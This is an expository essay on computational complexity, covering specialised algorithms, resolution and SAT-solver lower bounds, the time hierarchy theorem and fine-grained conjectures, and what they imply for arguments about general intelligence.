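# Specialised algorithms and general-purpose problem solvers: how step counts scale and what this means for general intelligence

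## The question and the terms it needs

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how many steps it takes to solve a problem and how fast that number grows as the problem gets larger. For many problems it grows steeply, but for some of these a specialised algorithm, which uses the structure of one class of problem and works only on that class, eliminates most of the steps. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from these facts that a single general-purpose intelligence must be weak or cannot exist. An eighteenth-century puzzle provides most of what we need to examine that inference.

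Seven bridges crossed the river Pregel in Königsberg, connecting its two banks and two islands. People in the city wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once and end where it began. One way to find out is to list every order of the bridges and check each one. Seven bridges have 5,040 orders, so a person could check them all by hand. *Computational Complexity for Physicists* (Mertens, 2002) recounts that Leonhard Euler, who settled the puzzle in 1736, thought this method too tedious, and useless for a city with many more bridges. He instead counted the bridges at each piece of land. A walker who enters a piece of land by one bridge has to leave it by another, so a round trip uses the bridges at each piece of land in pairs. In Königsberg, all four pieces of land had an odd number of bridges, so no such walk existed. Conversely, if every piece of land has an even number of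 bridges, and the bridges connect the whole city, then such a walk exists.

Both methods give the answer "no". The time they take differs a little with seven bridges and enormously with twenty, which can be crossed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A computer that checked a billion orders a second could need 77 years to go through them, while Euler's test requires counting only forty bridge-ends.

Listing and checking has the advantage of needing almost no knowledge of the puzzle. It works on any problem with a finite number of candidate answers and a way to check each one. Euler's test answers only one question, though it does so for every possible city. If the walker instead wants to visit every piece of land exactly once, and doesn't care about using every bridge, counting odd and even no longer gives the answer. This is the Hamiltonian circuit problem, and *Computers and Intractability* (Garey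 and Johnson, 1979), the standard textbook on hard problems, includes it among its six basic examples of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

A general-purpose solver is a method or system that people can apply to many classes of problem without rebuilding it for each. Listing and checking fits that description. So does Euler, who did much other mathematics and found the specialised test by thinking about the bridges. A comparison of general systems with specialised ones depends heavily on which of these two kinds of general solver the writer has in mind.

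### Counting steps

Garey and Johnson define a *problem* as a general question with some values left open, and an *instance* as the same question with those values filled in. In their example, the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city in a set once, given the distances between the cities. One instance has four cities, with distances of 10, 5, 9, 6, 9 and 3 between the six pairs, and its shortest tour has length 27. An algorithm solves the problem only if it produces a correct answer on every instance. A program that nearly always finds a very short tour therefore does not solve the travelling salesman problem, though it may be useful in practice.

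*Instance size*, written n, is the length of the instance's description, though people often use a stand-in such as the number of cities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the stand-in must be chosen carefully when the instances are numbers. Trial division, the simplest way to find the factors of a number x, tries every smaller number as a divisor and so takes about x divisions. But the size of the instance is the number of digits in x, and each extra binary digit doubles the work. A 60-digit binary numeral can already represent a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Euclid's method for deciding whether two numbers share a factor, which takes repeated remainders, needs only about five remainders per decimal digit.

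The *step count* of a method is the number of elementary operations it uses, such as additions of two whole numbers, as a function of n. Counting operations instead of seconds makes the comparison independent of a computer's speed. The computer's design can still affect the step count, but the usual models of an ordinary computer can simulate one another with a slowdown no worse than some fixed power of the original step count.

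Two instances of the same size can still differ in cost, since some sorting methods, for example, finish sooner on a list that is already partly in order. Theorists deal with this by taking the *worst case*, the instance of size n on which the method needs the most steps. If t(x) is the step count on instance x, then the worst-case step count is

T(n) = max { t(x) : x has size n }.

Mertens calls this worst-case view pessimistic and notes that typical instances of a hard problem are often easy. A steep worst-case step count is therefore a guarantee about the hardest instances and may be a poor forecast for the next one.

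A method runs in *polynomial time* if its step count stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, up to a constant factor. It takes *exponential time* if the count multiplies by a constant each time n grows by one, as 2ⁿ does. (Garey and Johnson use "exponential" for everything that is not polynomial.) The distinction owes much to the mathematician Jack Edmonds, who in *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (1965) studied how to pair off as many points of a network as possible when only linked points may form a pair. The obvious method takes exponential time. Edmonds gave one that needs at most on the order of n⁴ steps for n points, and proposed calling such algorithms "good". He also remarked that in practice the difference between polynomial and exponential growth often matters more than the difference between a method that eventually finishes and one that never does.

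The table converts four step counts into time on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

| Step count | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 nanoseconds | 50 nanoseconds | 100 nanoseconds |
| n² | 100 nanoseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| n³ | 1 microsecond | 125 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 2ⁿ | 1 microsecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

At n = 10, n³ and 2ⁿ are almost equal (1,000 steps against 1,024). Someone who tested both methods only on small instances would not expect the figures in the last two columns.

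The travelling salesman problem belongs on the bottom row or below it. Witzgall, in a history of Edmonds's paper also titled *Paths, Trees, and Flowers*, considers a tour from Washington through the 48 state capitals of the contiguous United States. A computer that spent one nanosecond on each possible tour would need more than 3 × 10⁴⁴ years. But a huge number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. Mertens compares the travelling salesman problem with the problem of assigning n workers to n tasks at the lowest total cost. The assignment problem has the same cost formula and even more candidates, n! compared with (n−1)! tours. The only difference is that the salesman must make a single loop through all the cities, whereas an assignment may consist of several separate loops. A known algorithm solves the assignment problem in about n³ steps, but nobody has found a polynomial-time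 algorithm for the travelling salesman problem.

There is indirect evidence that nobody will find a polynomial-time algorithm for the travelling salesman problem. A problem is quickly checkable if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that can be verified in polynomial time. Whether a tour of at most 500 kilometres exists is quickly checkable, because anyone shown such a tour can add up the distances. A problem is *NP-hard* if every quickly checkable problem translates into it in polynomial time. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every quickly checkable problem, including many in scheduling and circuit design that people have worked on separately for decades. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. This question, known as whether P equals NP, is the best-known open problem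 in the field.

### What more computing buys

Suppose a method takes nᵏ steps and the available computing is just enough for instances of size n. If the computing grows by a factor of C, the largest solvable size m satisfies mᵏ = C · nᵏ, so m = C^(1/k) · n. If the method instead takes 2ⁿ steps, then 2ᵐ = C · 2ⁿ, so m = n + log₂ C. Extra computing multiplies the solvable size in the first case but only adds to it in the second.

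If C is one million, the solvable size grows by a factor of 1,000 for a method that takes n² steps and by a factor of 100 for one that takes n³, but by only about 20 units for one that takes 2ⁿ. On the billion-step machine, a million times as many steps takes eleven and a half days instead of one second. In that time, the n² method goes from instances of size about 31,600 to 31.6 million, the n³ method from 1,000 to 100,000, and the 2ⁿ method from 29 to 49. A method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps gains about 145 units from the same million-fold increase, but the next 145 units require another million-fold increase.

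A better algorithm can change the formula for the number of steps, which faster hardware cannot do. How often this happens varies widely between problems. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) cites an earlier survey which found that, for problems of size one million, algorithms had become faster by a median of 15% a year, and 30% of them had improved faster than hardware.

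These formulas also help clarify the word "tractable", whose ambiguity causes trouble in arguments about AI. Theorists call a problem tractable if it has a polynomial-time algorithm. The Stanford entry lists several oddities of this convention. A problem that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable, though no computer could solve any but the tiniest instances, and one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as intractable, though a computer could quickly solve any instance of ordinary size. Mertens defends the convention by arguing that such cases hardly ever arise. A polynomial algorithm usually comes from some insight into the problem, and the exponent is then typically 1, 2 or 3.

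Some critics of AI forecasts use a different standard for what counts as hard. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern's essay against such critics, quotes the writer Ramez Naam, for whom even n² is an obstacle. Naam argues that if designing intelligence is an n² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from the formula above with C = 2 and k = 2, since doubling the budget multiplies the reachable size by √2, or about 1.41, which is roughly 70% of 2. The calculation assumes that a level of intelligence behaves like an instance size, and that twice the intelligence supplies exactly twice the computing budget. Naam offers it as an analogy, and its merits are a matter for the debate over superintelligence forecasts. He and the theorists are answering different questions. Theorists ask whether larger instances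 stay within reach as budgets grow, and with n² they do. Naam asks whether each round of effort yields enough to power a bigger round, and on his assumptions n² fails that test. One can accept both answers, but it is a mistake to switch from Naam's sense of "hard" to the theorists' sense within one argument.

### Three claims

Arguments from problem difficulty to the limits of general intelligence tend to run together three claims:

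1. Many problems are expensive for every method.
2. Specialised algorithms make some problems cheap that a general method would find expensive.
3. A single general intelligence is therefore weak, or impossible.

The first claim is a theorem for some problems, but for NP-hard problems it rests on the unproved belief that P and NP differ. In both cases the results usually concern exact answers on every instance. The LessWrong post *10 quick takes about AGI* infers from this that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people, which seems too strong. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* more reasonably argues that, with plenty of exceptions, a problem's complexity is decent evidence of its difficulty. The commenter's examples are sorting a list, which has a low step count and is easy, and simulating quantum mechanics, which appears to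 have a high one and is hard.

Euler's bridges and Edmonds's pairings establish the second claim, but how far it extends remains an open question. There is a limit to how much further step counts can be reduced. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a survey in which about half the problems already had exact algorithms whose growth rate nobody can improve. Some of those algorithms take very few steps, so the finding does not mean that half of all problems require many steps.

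The third claim does not follow from the other two. If a problem takes many steps by every method, including specialised ones, the first claim gives no reason to prefer a specialist to a generalist. In the second claim a specialist does beat a generalist, but that generalist works by listing and checking. A conclusion about general intelligence also requires the premise that an intelligent system is limited to methods of that sort, or that it cannot find, learn or borrow the specialised algorithm with tolerable effort. Euler was not limited to listing and checking. The no-free-lunch theorems might supply the missing premise, but they concern performance averaged over all possible problems, and they would have to apply to the problems that people and machines actually meet.

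In the third claim, "impossible" is harder to defend than "weak". As the same LessWrong commenter observes, if computational complexity ruled out general intelligence, humans would not have it. But the existence of humans does not refute "weak", because a general system might exist and still lose to a specialist on every task that anyone cares about. Whether it does depends on how much computation the general system needs to acquire the specialist's method.

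## How much a specialised algorithm can save

A specialised algorithm is worth acquiring only if it saves a lot of work. For most problems, nobody can say exactly how much it saves, because nobody has proved the minimum number of steps the general method needs. Such proofs exist for the four problems below. For sorting, the specialised algorithm reduces the number of steps by a small factor. For parity equations, the pigeonhole principle and perfect matching, it reduces the number of steps from exponential to polynomial.

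### Parity equations

A parity equation fixes whether an odd or an even number of yes/no variables are "yes". Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let ⊕ stand for addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Soos and Bryant (2023), in *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination*, work through this small system:

x₁ ⊕ x₂ = 1

x₁ ⊕ x₃ = 0

x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1

Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, adds equations together so that variables cancel. Adding the top equation to the middle one gives x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1, because x₁ ⊕ x₁ = 0. Adding the top equation to the bottom one gives x₃ = 0, so x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0.

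With n equations in n variables, the method clears one variable at a time. Clearing a variable takes up to n − 1 additions, and each addition touches about n entries, so the total is about n³ steps. At n = 100, the billion-step machine needs a millisecond for this, but trillions of years to try every combination. (Here the equations are given. Working out an unknown parity rule from examples is a different problem.)

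Listing and checking is a weak opponent, though, and a satisfiability solver is a fairer one. The satisfiability problem, SAT for short, starts from a list of clauses, each of which states that at least one of several conditions holds, and the task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. SAT is NP-hard. Engineers translate questions about circuits, software and planning into it, so a SAT solver is a general-purpose solver in the plainest sense. Parity equations translate too. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) gives the clauses for x ⊕ y ⊕ z = 1:

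- x or y or z
- x or not-y or not-z
- not-x or y or not-z
- not-x or not-y or z

Each clause excludes one of the four wrong combinations. An equation with k variables has 2ᵏ⁻¹ wrong combinations and needs that many clauses, unless the translator introduces extra variables.

Standard SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver sets variables one at a time and fills in whatever values the clauses then force. When a clause fails, the solver traces which settings caused the failure and adds a new clause that excludes that combination. Every added clause follows from earlier ones by a single rule, *resolution*, which derives "B or C" from "B or x" and "C or not-x". A formula has no solution exactly when repeated resolution leads to an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. So when a CDCL solver reports that no solution exists, its run contains a resolution proof of this.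 Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) conclude in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that a lower bound on the length of resolution proofs is also a lower bound on the solver's running time.

The Tseitin formulas are a case where that lower bound matters. Each starts from a network, with a yes/no variable for each link and a parity equation for each point, covering the links that meet there. A triangle with links a, b and c might have the equations a ⊕ b = 1, b ⊕ c = 0 and a ⊕ c = 0. Every link has two ends, so every variable occurs in exactly two equations. Adding all the equations therefore cancels the left side and leaves 1 on the right. This gives 0 = 1, so the system has no solution. The same happens in any network where an odd number of equations have a 1 on the right.

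Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs for formulas of this type. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) quotes a sharper bound for networks in which each point has few links but every sizeable group of points has many links to the rest. For such a network with n points, every resolution proof has at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0.

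Part of the reason is the notation. Adding the equations for a group of points leaves one equation about the links that lead out of the group. If fifty links lead out, Gaussian elimination stores a single equation with fifty variables, while the same information written as clauses takes 2⁴⁹ lines, or more than 500 trillion. *On bounded depth proofs for Tseitin formulas on the grid; revisited* (2022) describes this way of imitating elimination line by line, which works but takes exponential space. Urquhart's theorem is much stronger, since it rules out any other short resolution proof as well. Elimination uses the fact that two parity equations add up to a third, but clauses have no compact way to express the sum. Even verifying one sum can take exponentially many steps. According to *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024), resolution almost always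 needs that many when the two equations are long and are encoded with their variables in independent random orders.

The savings appear even on small formulas. Soos and Bryant tested Urquhart's family of formulas, whose smallest member has 153 variables and 408 clauses. Kissat, a leading CDCL solver, had not finished that one after 16 hours. CryptoMiniSat is also a CDCL solver, but it detects parity equations among the clauses and passes them to an elimination routine. It solved the same formula in one second and a member with 33,120 variables in less than five minutes. ZAP, the solver in *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability III* (2011), uses symmetries among the clauses instead of adding equations, and its search on Tseitin formulas grew at roughly n^2.6.

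### Pigeons and holes

If n + 1 pigeons occupy n holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. The corresponding SAT problem has a variable for whether each pigeon is in each hole, and clauses stating that every pigeon has a hole and that no two pigeons share one. With 50 holes, the formula has 2,550 variables and about 64,000 clauses. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof that such a formula has no solution is exponentially long in n. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) lists his result among the earliest exponential bounds for resolution. Raz, in *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds*, describes a lower bound of about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps that holds however many pigeons there are.

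A method that can add whole numbers finishes quickly. Take three pigeons and two holes, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be 1 or 0 according to whether each pigeon is in hole A. Because no two pigeons share the hole,

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, a₁ + a₃ ≤ 1, a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1.

Adding these gives 2(a₁ + a₂ + a₃) ≤ 3. The sum in brackets is a whole number and at most 1.5, so it is at most 1. Hole B likewise contains at most one pigeon, so the two holes contain at most two pigeons, but there are three. The same argument for n holes takes a polynomial number of steps. Logicians have also found polynomial-size proofs in richer systems of pure logic, as *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) describes.

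The counting method needs only the totals, not the identities of the pigeons. No line in a resolution proof can state a total, so resolution has to deal with particular pigeons in particular holes. The remedy for parity equations does not carry over. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution* (2026) studies a version in which each pigeon's hole is written as a binary number, and allows resolution to reason with parity equations as well as clauses. Proofs still need at least 2^(cn/log² n) lines, so a solver with a perfect routine for parity would still need a separate one for counting.

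### Perfect matching

A different general-purpose method, linear programming, is an alternative to Edmonds's polynomial-time algorithm for pairing off the points of a network. Solving a *linear program* means choosing numbers that make a weighted total as large or as small as possible while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Standard software does this efficiently if the list isn't too long, and people use it for scheduling, transport and much else.

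A linear program for perfect matching gives each link a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the link is part of the pairing, and requires the numbers at each point to add up to 1. These requirements are not enough. In a network of two separate triangles, setting all six links to ½ satisfies them, but no perfect matching exists because three points cannot pair off among themselves. The program must also require that, for every group with an odd number of points, the numbers on the links leading out of the group add up to at least 1. Edmonds proved that these inequalities complete the description, but a network of n points has exponentially many of them.

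In *The matching polytope has exponential extension complexity*, Rothvoss (2013) proved that any single linear program describing all perfect matchings on n points has at least 2^(cn) inequalities for some constant c > 0, even if it uses extra variables. The best earlier lower bound was on the order of n². He mentions that extra variables do help with the problem of linking all points of a network without forming loops. The obvious linear program for that problem, like the one for matching, has exponentially many inequalities, but a version with extra variables needs only about n³.

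Edmonds's algorithm never writes the list out. It uses the odd-group structure during its search, and when an odd loop blocks progress, it shrinks the loop to a single point. A linear-programming method can also avoid the full list by starting with a few inequalities and adding others as it needs them. Rothvoss notes that when a proposed solution violates an odd-group inequality, a known procedure can find a violated one in polynomial time. The theorem is therefore a limit on writing the whole problem down in advance, not on linear programming in general. Its bound also stops growing with n if the description can be off by a fixed percentage. Rothvoss adds that in practice general linear-programming software is very competitive on many problems, even where specialised algorithms have better theoretical running times.

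### Sorting

The last case, sorting, offers the smallest saving. A comparison sort uses only the results of comparing items two at a time, so it works on anything with an order. There are n! possible orders of n items, and k yes/no comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them. The sort therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is close to n log₂ n. For a million items, the minimum is about 18.5 million comparisons, and merge sort, a standard comparison sort, comes close to it.

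Radix sort avoids comparisons by using the digits of the keys. To sort 42, 17 and 12, it first distributes them into piles by last digit and collects the piles in order, which gives 42, 12, 17. It then distributes them by first digit, keeping the existing order within each pile, which gives 12, 17, 42. Keys with d digits take d passes, and each pass handles every item once, so for a fixed d the number of steps is proportional to the number of items. A million 32-bit numbers, each read as four digits in base 256, need four passes and four million placements.

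The saving in this example is less than fivefold, and smaller in practice if a placement takes longer than a comparison. It also depends on short keys. To give n items different keys, the number of digits must grow with log n, so the step count again grows as n log n. Radix sort exploits the structure of keys as numerals, using their digits to determine directly where each item belongs, whereas a comparison reveals only which of two items comes first.

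Each of the four lower bounds applies only to methods that work in a particular format (clauses, a single list of inequalities, or pairwise comparisons). The bounds do not cover programs that can change format, as CryptoMiniSat does when it finds parity equations. Bounds that hold for every algorithm are much harder to prove. The four cases show that a general method can be exponentially worse than a specialised one, but not how often this happens on the problems people bring to a general solver.

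### Why general SAT solvers often succeed

SAT solvers are the best-studied test of that. *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness* (Buss, 2018) contrasts the exponential bounds for resolution with the performance of practical solvers, which almost routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables. Many of these formulas come from industry, especially hardware and software verification. There are two theoretical reasons to expect the solvers to fail. Some formulas have no short resolution proof, and Singh and colleagues cite a recent result that finding a short proof is NP-hard even when one exists.

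The annual SAT Competition tests solvers on a deliberately demanding set of formulas. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, report that the winner of the main track, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. Entrants submit many of the formulas themselves, so this result does not estimate the success rate in industry. In 2026 the winner solved 276, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a report by the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob. The number and choice of formulas change from year to year, so the drop from 327 does not mean that solvers got worse. Also in 2026, Mallob solved 301 formulas on 800 processor cores with a limit of 200 seconds per formula, which allows 32 times as much total computing per formula as the main track. If both tracks used the same formulas, as the group's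 comparison implies, Mallob solved only 25 more than the main-track winner with that extra computing, though the two are different solvers.

The 2026 main-track winner combined Kissat with satsuma, a symmetry-breaking tool. If several objects in a formula are interchangeable, like the pigeons above, any solution has many equivalent copies, and symmetry breaking adds constraints that exclude most of them. In November 2025, *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* still described the technique as outside the mainstream of SAT solving, partly because it is very hard to implement correctly. Some of the performance of the best general solver of 2026 therefore comes from a specialised component.

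Language models have begun to improve these solvers too. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, had coding agents rewrite five solvers from the 2024 competition over 70 rounds, using results on the 2024 formulas as feedback. The best rewritten solver solved 347 of the 2025 formulas, and the official winner solved 334. Both numbers come from the team's own machines, on which the winner did slightly better than in the official contest. The gain is modest, about 4%, and the basic method is unchanged.

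Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, complained in a magazine column that nobody understood why the solvers' rules of thumb work so well on industrial formulas. Researchers have since tested several explanations, most of them based on some measurable feature of the formula.

One candidate explanation is clustering. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found that the variables in most industrial formulas form communities, with many connections within each community and few between them, while those in random formulas do not. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) cites a moderate correlation between clustering and running time. But Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that SAT remains NP-hard on formulas with good community structure, so clustering alone cannot be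 the explanation. Another candidate is a small *backdoor*, a set of variables that, once fixed, make the rest of the formula easy to solve. Singh and colleagues report that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and that backdoor size is a poor predictor of running time.

A third is treewidth, which measures how far a formula's network of variables is from being a tree. Specialised algorithms can solve formulas of small treewidth quickly. Singh and colleagues object that industrial formulas typically have large treewidth and are easy anyway. Their example is formulas from bounded model checking, in which engineers test whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within K steps by joining K copies of the circuit into one formula. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, count the same type of formula as having small treewidth.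 They object that all of these formulas should then be easy, but they found that some were not. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but on either one treewidth fails to explain the solvers' behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues increased K from 1 to as much as 100 for 766 circuits to see how a CDCL solver's running time grew. It grew linearly for 333 circuits, polynomially but faster than linearly for 268, and exponentially for 148. The other 17 had too few data points. These labels come from curves fitted over a limited range, so they don't establish how running time grows at larger K. Still, about a fifth of the circuits already showed exponential growth, which contradicts the usual view that industrial formulas are simply easy. Clause learning matters a good deal, since with an older search method that lacks it, running time grew linearly for only 169 circuits and exponentially for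 236. Clustering was equally strong in the linear and exponential groups.

The explanation that Zhang and colleagues favour is the *proofdoor*, which Singh and colleagues introduced. Suppose one can cut an unsolvable formula into k chunks and work through them in order, keeping after each chunk only a short summary of what it implies for the rest. Let c be the largest number of clauses in a summary, w the width of the most tangled chunk, and s the largest number of clauses from one summary that any clause in the next depends on. Singh and colleagues prove that a formula with n variables then has a resolution proof of size at most proportional to

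n · 3^(w+s) · k · c.

If w and s grow no faster than log n, the factor 3^(w+s) is at most a power of n. If k and c also grow no faster than n, the whole proof has polynomial size. Formulas expressing that floating-point addition gives the same result in either order meet these conditions, despite having large width overall. An idealised CDCL solver, meaning one that always chooses the right variable to set next, can find the short proof.

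The evidence that real solvers work this way is encouraging but incomplete. On most linear circuits that Zhang and colleagues could analyse, the summaries stayed small and the solver derived their content in the expected order. On exponential circuits, the summaries they computed usually grew exponentially. The evidence for a difference in the order of derivation is weaker. With one way of computing summaries, 102 of the 133 linear circuits whose analysis finished showed the expected order, compared with 7 of 18 exponential ones. With another, 41 of 48 linear circuits and 3 of 4 exponential ones did, so the groups barely differed. The analysis ran out of time on most exponential circuits, and the team left the polynomial group out of this part of the study.

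In their most revealing experiment, they took circuits with linear growth and rearranged the formulas without changing the logical problem. They shuffled the order of the clauses and of the conditions within each clause, and occasionally swapped a variable's "yes" and "no". Solving time rose by 738% on average. Much of the solver's speed therefore came from the order in which the translation program had written the formula, which follows the circuit's sequence of steps. A general solver can use structure that nobody has explicitly described, provided the problem is written in a way that lets the solver's rules of thumb find it.

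No algorithm can tell in advance, for every family of formulas, whether such a solver suits it. Singh and colleagues prove that the question of whether a given family has polynomial-size resolution proofs is undecidable.

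## Step counts that no algorithm can avoid

A program can avoid the bounds on resolution proofs and comparison sorts by changing format, but other bounds apply to every program. The oldest comes from the time hierarchy theorem, whose proof relies on almost no details of how computers work.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the computational complexity of algorithms*, proved that a computer with more time can solve more problems. The modern version is about Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. If a program can keep track of the step count f(n) while it runs, and g(n) · log g(n) grows more slowly than f(n), then some yes/no problem has an algorithm that takes on the order of f(n) steps but none that takes on the order of g(n). For random-access machines, which are closer to real computers, Maass and Slaman quote a version in which f(n)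 only has to exceed g(n) by a factor that grows without limit.

The proof constructs a problem, D, on which every fast program fails. Let f(n) = n³ and g(n) = n². Each instance of D is the text of a program, n characters long. To find the right answer, we run that program on its own text for up to n³ simulation steps. If the program answers "yes" within that limit, the right answer is "no". Otherwise, it is "yes".

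This procedure solves D in about n³ steps. Suppose some program Q solves D in at most c · n² steps, for some constant c. Simulating Q takes longer than running it, by a factor of order log n, so with a short text the simulation might run out of time. But adding comments to Q's text makes n larger without changing what Q does, and for large enough n the simulation finishes within n³ steps. The right answer for Q's own text is then the opposite of the answer Q gives, so Q does not solve D.

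The same argument works for n^(k+1) and nᵏ, whatever k is. Wikipedia's article *Time hierarchy theorem* gives the example of problems that some algorithm solves in n⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps but none solves in n⁴⁹⁹⁹. So no solver with a fixed polynomial budget, such as n¹⁰ steps, can solve every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm. The limit comes from the budget, so it applies to specialised algorithms as much as to general ones. It also applies to a system with a fixed amount of computation per answer, but not to a solver that can run for as long as a problem requires. This is relevant to how long a language model's chain of thought has to be.

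The theorem is less useful for familiar problems. D was constructed only to make fast programs fail, and nobody needs its answers. The theorem also leaves P versus NP open, because it compares larger and smaller amounts of ordinary computing time, not the difficulty of finding a solution with that of checking one.

### Chess on large boards

One can get from D to a natural problem by translation, as in the definition of NP-hardness. If every problem solvable in exponential time translates into problem X in polynomial time, then X has no polynomial-time algorithm. Otherwise all those problems would have one too, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

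Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein found such a translation into chess in their paper *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position on an n-by-n board takes time exponential in n. This bound holds for every algorithm and needs no unproved assumption.

The bound does not apply to ordinary chess, which has a fixed board and therefore a finite number of positions. A table covering every position would answer any question at once, though it would be far too large to build. The proof also requires dropping the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. If a drawing rule limits games to a polynomial number of moves, an algorithm can find the winner with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody has proved that problems of that type need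 more than polynomial time. The theorem also concerns perfect play from the worst positions, whereas chess programs beat the best human players without playing perfectly.

### Searching without clues

In black-box search, a solver learns about candidates only by testing them. Suppose that exactly one of N candidates is correct, and that each is equally likely to be the one. A failed test eliminates a single candidate and reveals nothing about the others, so no order of testing is better than any other. The average number of tests is

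(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2,

or about half the candidates.

A quantum computer can use fewer tests, because a single test can act on a weighted combination of candidates. In 1996, Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that needs on the order of √N tests. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved a matching lower bound in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996), so Grover's algorithm is the best possible up to a constant factor.

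*Lecture Notes on Quantum Algorithms for Scientific Computation* (2022) gives a short proof that compares a run with a correct candidate to a run with none. Each test has a total weight of 1 to spread over the N candidates. Making candidate x correct can change the computer's state only through the weight that the tests put on x. After k tests, the sum of the squared changes over all N choices of x is at most 4k². But the algorithm can reliably identify every x only if each change exceeds some fixed amount, so the sum must be at least proportional to N. Therefore k must be at least proportional to √N.

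With n yes/no choices there are 2ⁿ candidates, and a quantum search takes about 2^(n/2) tests. At n = 100, that is about 2⁵⁰ tests. At a billion tests a second, the quantum search would take about 13 days, while testing every candidate would take trillions of years. But adding two more choices still doubles the number of tests the quantum search needs.

Both bounds assume that the solver cannot look inside the problem. For the bridges of Königsberg, they would apply only to someone who was not allowed to see the map. Once a solver can examine the problem itself, as *Quantum Computation Beyond the Circuit Model* (2008) explains, there are essentially no techniques for proving lower bounds, for quantum or ordinary computers. (The no-free-lunch theorems extend the black-box view to an average over all possible problems.)

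### Bounds that rest on conjectures

For most problems that people care about, the main evidence for a high step count is that nobody has found a faster method. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, describes how little anyone has proved. A Turing machine that takes T steps can be converted into a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, with on the order of T log T gates, so lower bounds on circuit size could give lower bounds on time. But nobody has proved that any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the length of the input.

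Researchers therefore prove conditional bounds, which show that a problem needs at least a certain number of steps if some well-tested conjecture is true. The conjecture P ≠ NP is too coarse to settle whether a problem needs n² steps or n³, so *fine-grained complexity*, the study of exact exponents, uses sharper conjectures. As late as March 2026, *Universe Reduction for APSP* (2026) named three of these as the field's core assumptions: the strong exponential time hypothesis, the 3SUM hypothesis and the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis. By the end of October, refutations of all three had been announced.

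In the table below, k-SAT is the satisfiability problem with at most k conditions in each clause, n is the number of variables, numbers or points, and ε is any fixed positive number, however small.

| Conjecture | Content | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm | Open |
| Exponential time hypothesis (ETH) | 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0 | Refutation announced, under review |
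| Strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) | For every ε, some k makes k-SAT take at least 2^((1−ε)n) steps | Refutation announced, under review |
| 3SUM | No method decides in n^(2−ε) steps whether three of n numbers add up to zero | Refuted |
| All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) | No method finds all the shortest distances in a network of n points in n^(3−ε) steps | Refuted |
| Satisfiability hypothesis (SH) | SAT on formulas of length L has no algorithm that takes 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps | Open |
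| Orthogonal vectors | Choosing one vector from each of k lists of n, so that no coordinate is 1 in all of them, takes more than n^(k−ε) steps | Open |

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. The saving is tiny. For a billion numbers, n² is less than 2% larger than n^1.9992, and constant factors could easily cancel the difference.

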